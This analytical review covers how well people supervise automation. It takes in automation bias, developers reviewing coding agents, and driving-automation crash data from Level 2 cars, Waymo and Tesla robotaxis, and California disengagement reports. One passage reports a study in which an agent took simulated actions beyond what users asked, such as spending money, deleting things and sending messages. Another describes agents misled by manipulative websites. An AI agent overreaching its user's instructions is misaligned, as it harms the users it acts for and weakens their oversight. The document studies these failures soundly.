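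Other studies in realistic settings do not settle the matter. Jamieson and Skraaning list six with professional or military participants, including two of their own. Three of them measured how people performed after the automation failed, and none found that more automation made their performance worse. These were mostly small studies, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that laboratory results therefore cannot predict performance in complex ones. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few real operators and call the question open. That seems right, because the evidence that more automation makes people worse at recovering from its failures is reasonably good for novices on simple tasks, but nobody has yet shown or ruled out this effect in trained crews.

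### Worse recovery from rarer failures

Even if people became much worse at recovering from failures as automation increased, that would not show that risk rises with automation, because the more automated system may also fail less often. Suppose a firm replaces one system with a more automated one, as in the invented figures below.

| | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours | 1,000 | 100 |
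| Share of failures from which people do not recover | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful failures per million hours | 100 | 50 |

People are five times as likely to fail at recovery with the second system, but its failures are a tenth as frequent, so the risk ratio is 0.5. If the second system failed 300 times per million hours, harmful failures would rise to 150 and the ratio would be 1.5. Risk rises only if recovery worsens by a larger factor than reliability improves.

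Experiments on supervision can fill in the middle row of such a table but not the top row, because the experimenter decides how often the automation fails. Only records of real use can supply the actual failure rate and the severity of losses.

The middle row may also be inaccurate. Most experiments present several failures in one session, since waiting for natural failures might take years. People often miss the first failure of a system that has been working well and then catch later ones, so these experiments may make supervisors look more alert than they would be with a system that fails once a year. Using students probably has the opposite effect, because they know less about the task than professionals do.

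### Drivers and people who take advice

Driving automation at SAE Levels 2 and 3 depends on the same kind of supervision. In experiments, drivers who know more about the traffic around them take over faster when the automation has a problem, and drivers pay more attention to other tasks the longer the car drives itself. Together, these findings suggest that takeovers should get worse after long periods of automated driving.

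The evidence on drivers' attention is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found unhelpful levels of mental workload during partly automated driving, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Results also vary on how often drivers look away from the road. Slow takeovers in a simulator don't establish how often drivers crash, which has to be measured on real roads.

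Supervision can fail even when people have plenty of time and nothing to steer. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag and to act on its wrong advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment in which people made decisions using a model's numerical score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because they anchored on it.

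The earlier calculations were based on independent checks, but a doctor who moves towards the AI's answer is not checking it independently and is most likely to be misled when the AI is wrong.

### Reviewing the work of software agents

Studies of software agents have begun to test these ideas on the kind of supervision developers now rely on. The clearest contrast is between visible and silent errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that the automatic checks caught, or had a silent defect that they missed. Every participant saw all three kinds of result while the researchers recorded their actions, gaze and pulse.

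Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident that the code was fine. Many did review the code, but some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. Counting clicks or minutes spent on review would therefore overstate how much protection a reviewer gives. The result also supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

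Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then letting it carry on once it seemed to be doing well. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. These accounts are weak evidence because they rely on people's memories of their own habits, but they fit the laboratory finding that people watch automation less when it is reliable and watch it more closely again after a visible failure, at least for a while.

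Better displays can help people supervise agents, but they can also reassure people about wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing people what an agent had done. Its 12 participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was correct, often saying that its process looked reasonable. Both effects are uncertain because the study was so small.

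People can miss an agent's actions even while watching it work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate users, for instance by claiming that an item was about to sell out. Supervisors often prevented harm by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, but this left the work unfinished. They also tended to look only at the item the agent had picked. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

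*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished work does not reliably catch its errors, and makes the common recommendation that people supervise the agent while it runs. The silent defects support the first claim, but the recommendation requires sustained attention, which Bainbridge thought people could not give to a system that rarely goes wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control. It recommends measuring how many problems people detect and how well they recover, since the presence of an approval button shows neither.

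In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, deleting things and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another had a model review each action automatically. The third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent could take each kind without asking, had to ask first or could never take it.

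People who were asked to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. Automated review blocked about 54%, and rules that users wrote themselves blocked about 40%. The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved about two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

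People who received fewer requests were less careful, or at least more permissive, than the group that had to approve everything, though one might have expected them to read each request more carefully. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show why.

The results suggest that removing the last human check would multiply overreach by roughly 2.5. Per-action approval let through about 40% of the overreach, and an agent with no checks would have completed all of it. By comparison, removing a check that stops 90% of errors would multiply them by 10. The 2.5 ratio applies to unwanted actions, some of which would do little damage, and it comes from a test in which more than a third of the actions were bad.

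In ordinary use, bad actions are presumably much rarer, and a person who has approved hundreds of good ones may catch fewer than 60% of the bad ones. Removing the approver would then increase harm by an even smaller factor. If Bainbridge was right about attention, much of the increase in harm may come earlier, when people stop doing the work themselves and start approving an agent's work.

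## Road crashes at different levels of driving automation

Road driving is the best chance to compare risk between levels of automation in everyday use, because carmakers share one scale and some publish both crashes and miles driven. But the records cover the levels unevenly. Many new cars have Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and a few companies run Level 4 robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers.

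Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving these systems, but not the miles driven. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors.

### Level 2 systems

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, analyses insurance claims. Its early study *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) compared Nissan Rogues from the 2017 and 2018 model years with and without ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system. After adjusting for the cars' other safety features, HLDI found that those with the system had 12% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 28% to 43% fewer injury claims, depending on the type of insurance. But cars with the system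 made up only 2% of the insured time, and only one of these reductions was statistically significant. In a 2021 study that added another model year, HLDI found no benefit beyond that of automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when a collision is imminent.

Claims data could hide a real benefit, because they don't show what kind of road a crash happened on and many claims come from bumps in car parks, where a Level 2 system is no use. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police-reported crashes in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022 and estimated mileage from odometer readings. She studied 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. She counted only crashes in which a vehicle ran into the one ahead or drifted out of its lane, since a Level 2 system might prevent these.

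The table shows the crash rate of cars with a Level 2 system divided by the rate of cars with only the matching crash avoidance feature, such as emergency braking. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Crash type | Freeways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
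| BMW and Mini, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On freeways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer crashes of both kinds. But the difference was at least as large on slow local roads, where drivers seldom switch the system on, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains it. IIHS (2024) suggests headlights as a possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark.

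Cicchino knew which cars had a Level 2 system but not whether it was on when they crashed, so her results are compatible with large effects in either direction. In a field test that she cites, drivers with Volvo's system had it on for 8% to 20% of their freeway miles on average, depending on the version. If BMW owners used theirs for 20%, a true ratio of 1.17, the top of the interval for BMW, would mean that lane departures were 85% more frequent while the system was on. A ratio of 0.80, also inside the interval, would mean that the system prevented every lane departure while it was on.

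Comparing miles driven with the system on and off avoids this problem but introduces another, because drivers use these systems mostly on safer roads. Interstates accounted for 26% of miles driven in the United States in 2021 but 10% of crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate elsewhere. A system that people used only on interstates would look about three times as safe as ordinary driving even if it had no effect on safety. Cicchino cites a study by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published figures for freeway driving and found that crash rates with and without the Autopilot system were closer than Tesla had reported.

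Tesla still says that drivers who supervise its newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. Motorhead counted 950 crashes in NHTSA's records between January and September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. This shows that risk rose only if miles driven with the systems on grew by less than that.

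Raw crash counts are also a poor basis for comparing levels. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, analysed more than 2,500 federal crash reports at these two levels but had no figures for miles driven at either. NHTSA requires Level 2 reports only for more serious crashes, so the two sets of reports also differ in severity. Outsiders cannot always check the details of a case, because some federal records are partly redacted, including those in which Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the three deaths described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

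Later research hasn't isolated the effect of Level 2. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports on bundles of features and attributes the most noticeable added reductions to better emergency braking, both forwards and in reverse. Newer Level 2 systems could be safer than the early designs Cicchino studied, but they could also lead drivers to pay less attention, as the experiments on supervision suggest.

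### Waymo's driverless record

The evidence for Level 4 is much stronger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Ratio |
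|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. That is a ratio of about 0.05, but with so few crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.15. The ratio for all injuries is more precise because it is based on about 180 Waymo crashes.

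To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers take police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, since the driverless figures exclude freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. They also raise the injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

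The last adjustment raises the human injury rate by about 47%. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles, since an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

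IIHS researchers checked the comparison with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts in the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to Waymo's own estimate.

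The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo's figures show its greatest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the low figure. This is plausible because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, which police in different cities may record differently. The weighting towards busy districts probably also raises Waymo's benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rate is similar in the two cities. The size of Waymo's advantage in any one city therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure human drivers' crash rates.

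In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but from a small sample.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics, including Streetsblog USA, argue that average human drivers set too low a standard. The average does include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the average is the right standard for measuring how its cars change a city's safety, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover or for the crash rates of taxi drivers. The reply is fair, but the ratio shows only that Waymo's cars are safer than average traffic, which does not prove that they are safer than a careful professional driver.

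Other objections concern operating conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo did not use freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. This probably doesn't favour Waymo, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them makes human drivers look safer. Weather and time of day are harder to adjust for. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

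Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers under matching conditions. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), accidents with automated driving systems were less likely in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. The data cover only accidents, not safe trips, so a fleet that did more of its driving at dusk could have more accidents then without being worse at it. The study gives a reason to look for conditions where automated vehicles do badly even if their average is good, but it doesn't measure risk per mile.

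Jang also avoided mileage, and asked whether robotaxi crashes differ in kind from human drivers' crashes. The robotaxi crashes included far fewer single-vehicle crashes and far fewer in which one vehicle turned across another's path. The second result partly conflicts with the earlier finding on turning, but the two studies define turning differently, and Jang does not try to reconcile them.

Empty robotaxis complicate the injury figures because they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes with human ones and found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty robotaxi. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, against 66% of the human crashes. Among robotaxis with a passenger, the share was 44%. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury, but this figure does not apply to Waymo's lower crash rate.

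If a passenger in every car raised Waymo's injury rate by the same proportion as the increase from 28 to 44, the rate would be roughly 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Whether to make this correction depends on the question being asked. Carrying fewer people does reduce harm per mile, but empty miles transport nobody. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury rate would be about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger aboard, a little over a third of the benchmark.

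The most basic objection is that the data come from the company. Waymo's staff wrote its main safety papers, and IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo answers that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download its data and match its crashes to federal reports. The mileage still comes only from Waymo, but the company would need to have overstated it more than fivefold for its injury rate to equal the benchmark, or more than threefold to erase the difference that IIHS found.

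Companies also write the crash accounts that researchers read. Jang found that these accounts often omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. For example, they did not mention the airbag in 18% of crashes where one deployed. A researcher who relied on the text alone would miss some serious crashes. But Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, while about 200 would have matched the rate for human drivers.

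Insurers still lack credible data on claims, including repair costs and causes, according to their trade association NAMIC (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A 2024 study did find substantial reductions in liability claims for Waymo, but Waymo collaborated on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the reporting threshold

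Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, estimated early in 2026 that the monitored cars had been in 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles. Motorhead later counted 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without, based on federal filings through September 2026. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles, which works out to about 12 crashes per million miles.

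The 18-fold difference between Tesla's rate of 12 and Waymo's 0.67 doesn't measure their relative danger, because 0.67 counts only crashes with injuries and 12 counts every crash Tesla had to report. Jang's data allow a fairer comparison. They include 455 crashes from 2021 to 2024 over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or about 9 per million miles. Tesla's rate is higher, but it is based on only 24 crashes, and its 95% interval of about 8 to 18 includes Waymo's rate.

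The true difference may be larger. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in 2025, so Tesla probably did not have to report some minor collisions of the kind Waymo had reported earlier.

Comparing injury crashes avoids the change in threshold but leaves almost no data. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. Tesla's rate would then be 0.5 per million miles, slightly lower than Waymo's, but one event is consistent with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 2.8. That crash appears to be the one described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a passenger reported seeking medical care. Jang's coding rules would not count hitting a pothole as a collision, and without that case Tesla's injury rate would be zero.

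Monthly counts can mislead in the same way as totals. Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but its driverless mileage was also growing quickly. The total reached 380,000 miles in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and 1 million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On these figures, the crash rate fell by about half, from roughly 20 per million miles before August to roughly 10 afterwards, although Motorhead describes the rise in monthly crashes as a decline in safety. Tesla's own claim of "zero notable incidents" was just as careless, because the company had already had several reportable crashes.

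More recent figures are not yet useful. Tesla's Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in their first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). In December 2026, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether they included supervised driving. The label "driverless" also needs checking, since a remote operator was steering in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, usually because the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Three of the five happened after Tesla began to remove its monitors.

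### Rare events that averages hide

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare injury rates but not death rates. Palit and colleagues report 40,990 road deaths in the United States in 2023, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would produce three or four deaths. Even zero deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate, particularly because the national figure includes fast rural roads where Waymo does not operate.

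Crash rates also leave out what is unusual about a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. This would appear in a table as one serious-injury crash that another driver started, but it was one reason California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits. Every Cruise car ran similar software and might have done the same, so the company halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles.

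The case also shows a weakness in the federal data. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to submitting a false report.

The clearest example of many cars failing at once involved few crashes, if any. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road and worsened the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. This was a common-cause failure, because the cars shared one small pool of remote workers and the outage overloaded it.

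An average doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis are each stuck for one hour a year, for a total of 1,000 hours. If those hours are spread randomly, there is usually no more than one stuck car in the city at any time. If they all fall in the same hour, 1,000 cars block the streets together, perhaps with ambulances behind them.

Supervision does not remove the risk of shared faults. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes of Avride robotaxis, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them. Avride later recalled 223 vehicles because its software might change lanes without giving way.

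### Risk ratios between levels

These studies let us calculate some ratios between levels, but most of the ratios are seriously flawed. Cicchino's Nissan data cover three levels in one model of car. A car with only emergency braking is at Level 0, because the braking acts only for a moment. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, makes the car Level 1, and ProPILOT Assist makes it Level 2.

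| Step | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 to 1 | Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead on freeways | 0.90 (0.69–1.18) |
| Level 1 to 2 | The same | About 0.8 |
| Level 2 to 3 | No usable data | – |
| Level 3 to 4 | No usable data | – |
| Human traffic to Level 4 | Waymo, any injury | 0.18 |
| Human traffic to Level 4 | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | 0.32 |

The first two ratios are not evidence that automation reduced crashes, even though they are below 1. The interval for the first includes 1, and the second has the problem with headlights and unknown use. Both also cover only one type of crash.

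The ratios for Level 4 are far more reliable, but they compare it with a human benchmark that mixes cars at Levels 0, 1 and 2, rather than with Level 3. The data therefore can't exclude the possibility that risk rises at Level 2 or 3, where a person has to supervise or take over, and then falls at Level 4, where nobody does. They are still strong evidence against multiplicative growth over the whole scale. If every step raised the risk, Level 4 would be more dangerous than ordinary traffic, but on city streets Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile.

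This comparison may reflect differences in engineering rather than autonomy. Waymo reviews a system's safety before putting it on the road without a driver, so its Level 4 cars are ones that the company already believed to be safe. We cannot infer from their record what would happen if somebody removed the driver from an ordinary Level 2 car.

Tesla's robotaxis come closer to testing the effect of removing the supervisor. Based on Electrek's estimate, there were about 17.5 reported crashes per million miles with monitors and 12 without. The rate without monitors was therefore about 0.7 times the rate with them, with an interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.3. The interval excludes a doubling of risk, but the driverless miles came later, with newer software, more cities and probably a higher reporting threshold, and those differences could have hidden one.

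## What disengagement reports measure

Serious crashes are so rare that comparing levels of driving automation by their crash rates can take years. People take control from the machine much more often. From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing autonomous cars to report these takeovers, which it called disengagements. Journalists and campaigners often treated the yearly figures as a safety ranking.

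### California's definition and the last reports

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, gives the old definition of a disengagement. It was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. In a driverless car, it meant deactivating the technology to protect the public, the passengers or the car.

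Every company with a permit to test on public roads, with or without a driver, had to report each year to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies did not have to report driving in simulation, on private roads, in other states or below SAE Level 3. They also did not have to report driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. That exemption left out most of the driving by Waymo, the state's largest fleet. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, but its last disengagement report covered 3.3 million.

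The final reports covered more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Nearly half of those miles had no driver in the car. A year earlier, 12% of about 4.5 million miles were driverless, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). A statewide rate would therefore combine testing with and without a driver, in different proportions each year.

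The average distance between disengagements for Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber, fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in a year. Consumer Watchdog, which opposes Uber's plans, reported these figures in a press release, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. They match the totals the group took from DMV data, which are 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles and then 244 in 157,561 miles.

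Nuro's disengagement rate rose 3.2-fold, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 4.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. But the totals can't show whether its software got worse, its drivers became more cautious or it moved to harder roads. In the same year, Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement and Waymo averaged 19,234, but this difference doesn't establish that Zoox was three times as safe. The California DMV cautioned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

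### Why a substitute for crashes is tempting

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If an autonomous fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about three deaths. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

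Other goals take much longer. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
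| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's 271 million driverless miles nearly equal the smallest figure for deaths, 275 million. But they are only about a thirtieth of the 8.8 billion needed to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. These calculations also assume that the rate stays constant, although companies keep changing their software and moving into new cities.

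*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed that other evidence can reduce the mileage needed to confirm a safety target. For example, engineers might already have verified a simple backup system that stops the car safely. But even with such evidence, some targets are too demanding to confirm in practice.

Disengagements accumulate much faster than deaths. Estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At Waymo's latest disengagement rate, a fleet would record that many in 1.8 million miles, and at Nuro's, in 62,000. A company could therefore measure its disengagement rate precisely within months, but the rate is useful for judging safety only if it rises and falls with harm.

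### What raises and lowers the count

Some disengagements begin when the car detects a fault and alerts the driver, and others when the driver decides to step in. Zhao and colleagues point out that a driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation, because the ride is uncomfortable or an unfamiliar traffic pattern looks risky. They also point out that the car and the driver may both miss a dangerous situation, in which case no disengagement occurs.

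The count also depends on how much the driver trusts the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that disengagements may become rarer as drivers gain confidence in a car that has not improved. Better software can have a similar effect, because the experiments on supervision suggest that drivers who rarely need to step in may pay less attention. Zhao and colleagues worry that treating the rate as a safety score would encourage companies to reduce disengagements instead of making their cars safer.

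Harder roads also raise the count. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. A company that tests in heavy traffic to find faults will have more takeovers than one that repeats an easy route, even with the same software.

Each company also decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site. Google's early reports included driver takeovers only if safety required them. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any switch out of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed this broader reading would have reported more disengagements than Google for the same driving. The DMV also set no standard categories for the causes of disengagements,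 according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), so researchers devised their own.

Even a takeover for safety reasons does not always mean that the driver prevented a crash. Google reported 69 such takeovers between September 2014 and November 2015 and simulated what would have happened without them. In the simulations, 13 of the 69 (19%) ended in a collision. The other 56 still involved safety problems, such as misreading a traffic light or failing to give way to a pedestrian.

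### Disengagements compared with crashes

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports from the same period. Average disengagement rates ranged from 1.1 per 1,000 miles at Google to 980 at Mercedes-Benz, almost a 900-fold difference. Google had nine of the ten crashes because it drove 92% of the miles. The other companies drove about 36,000 miles and had one crash, close to the 0.8 expected at Google's crash rate. Crash rates therefore did not visibly differ between Google and the other companies, but with only one crash outside Google, the data could easily have missed a real difference.

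Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's monthly crashes and its monthly autonomous miles. This supports using mileage as the measure of exposure but does not show that disengagements predict crashes. The correlation between running totals was 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both totals can only rise.

Dixit and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.73 between how often cars disengaged by themselves and how often drivers took over. They attribute this to trust, since drivers who have seen the system fail may be quicker to intervene. Difficult roads could produce the same pattern by causing both kinds of disengagement. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported the two kinds separately, so the correlation may also partly reflect differences between those two companies.

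Later studies give very different numbers of disengagements per crash. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis that found one crash for every 178 disengagements. According to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, Boggs and colleagues examined 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or one crash for every 1,289 disengagements, although some of the crashes may have had nothing to do with a disengagement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, none of the 2,578 disengagements that companies reported in 2016 led to a crash.

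These ratios vary partly because the companies with the most disengagements per mile may drive very little. In 2016, Waymo drove more than 95% of the autonomous miles in California but had 124 disengagements, about 5% of the total. Adding or removing one small company with a high rate could therefore change the number of disengagements per crash without changing how dangerous any car was, so there is no stable ratio for converting disengagements into crashes.

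Companies can use disengagement counts to plan road tests. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and found the models useful for predicting future disengagements. They advise against using the trend in disengagements to decide whether a car is safe, because the latest software update may have made the car worse.

### What California collects now

California dropped disengagement reports on 28 April 2026 because, according to the California DMV, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding them. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) records that the agency replaced them with reports of system failures after companies and others commented on its draft rules. The change therefore suited the companies, but it also addressed criticisms that independent researchers had made for years.

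What a company must report now depends on its permit, as the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Yes | No | Mainly Level 3 |
| Vehicle immobilisations | No | Yes | Mainly Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

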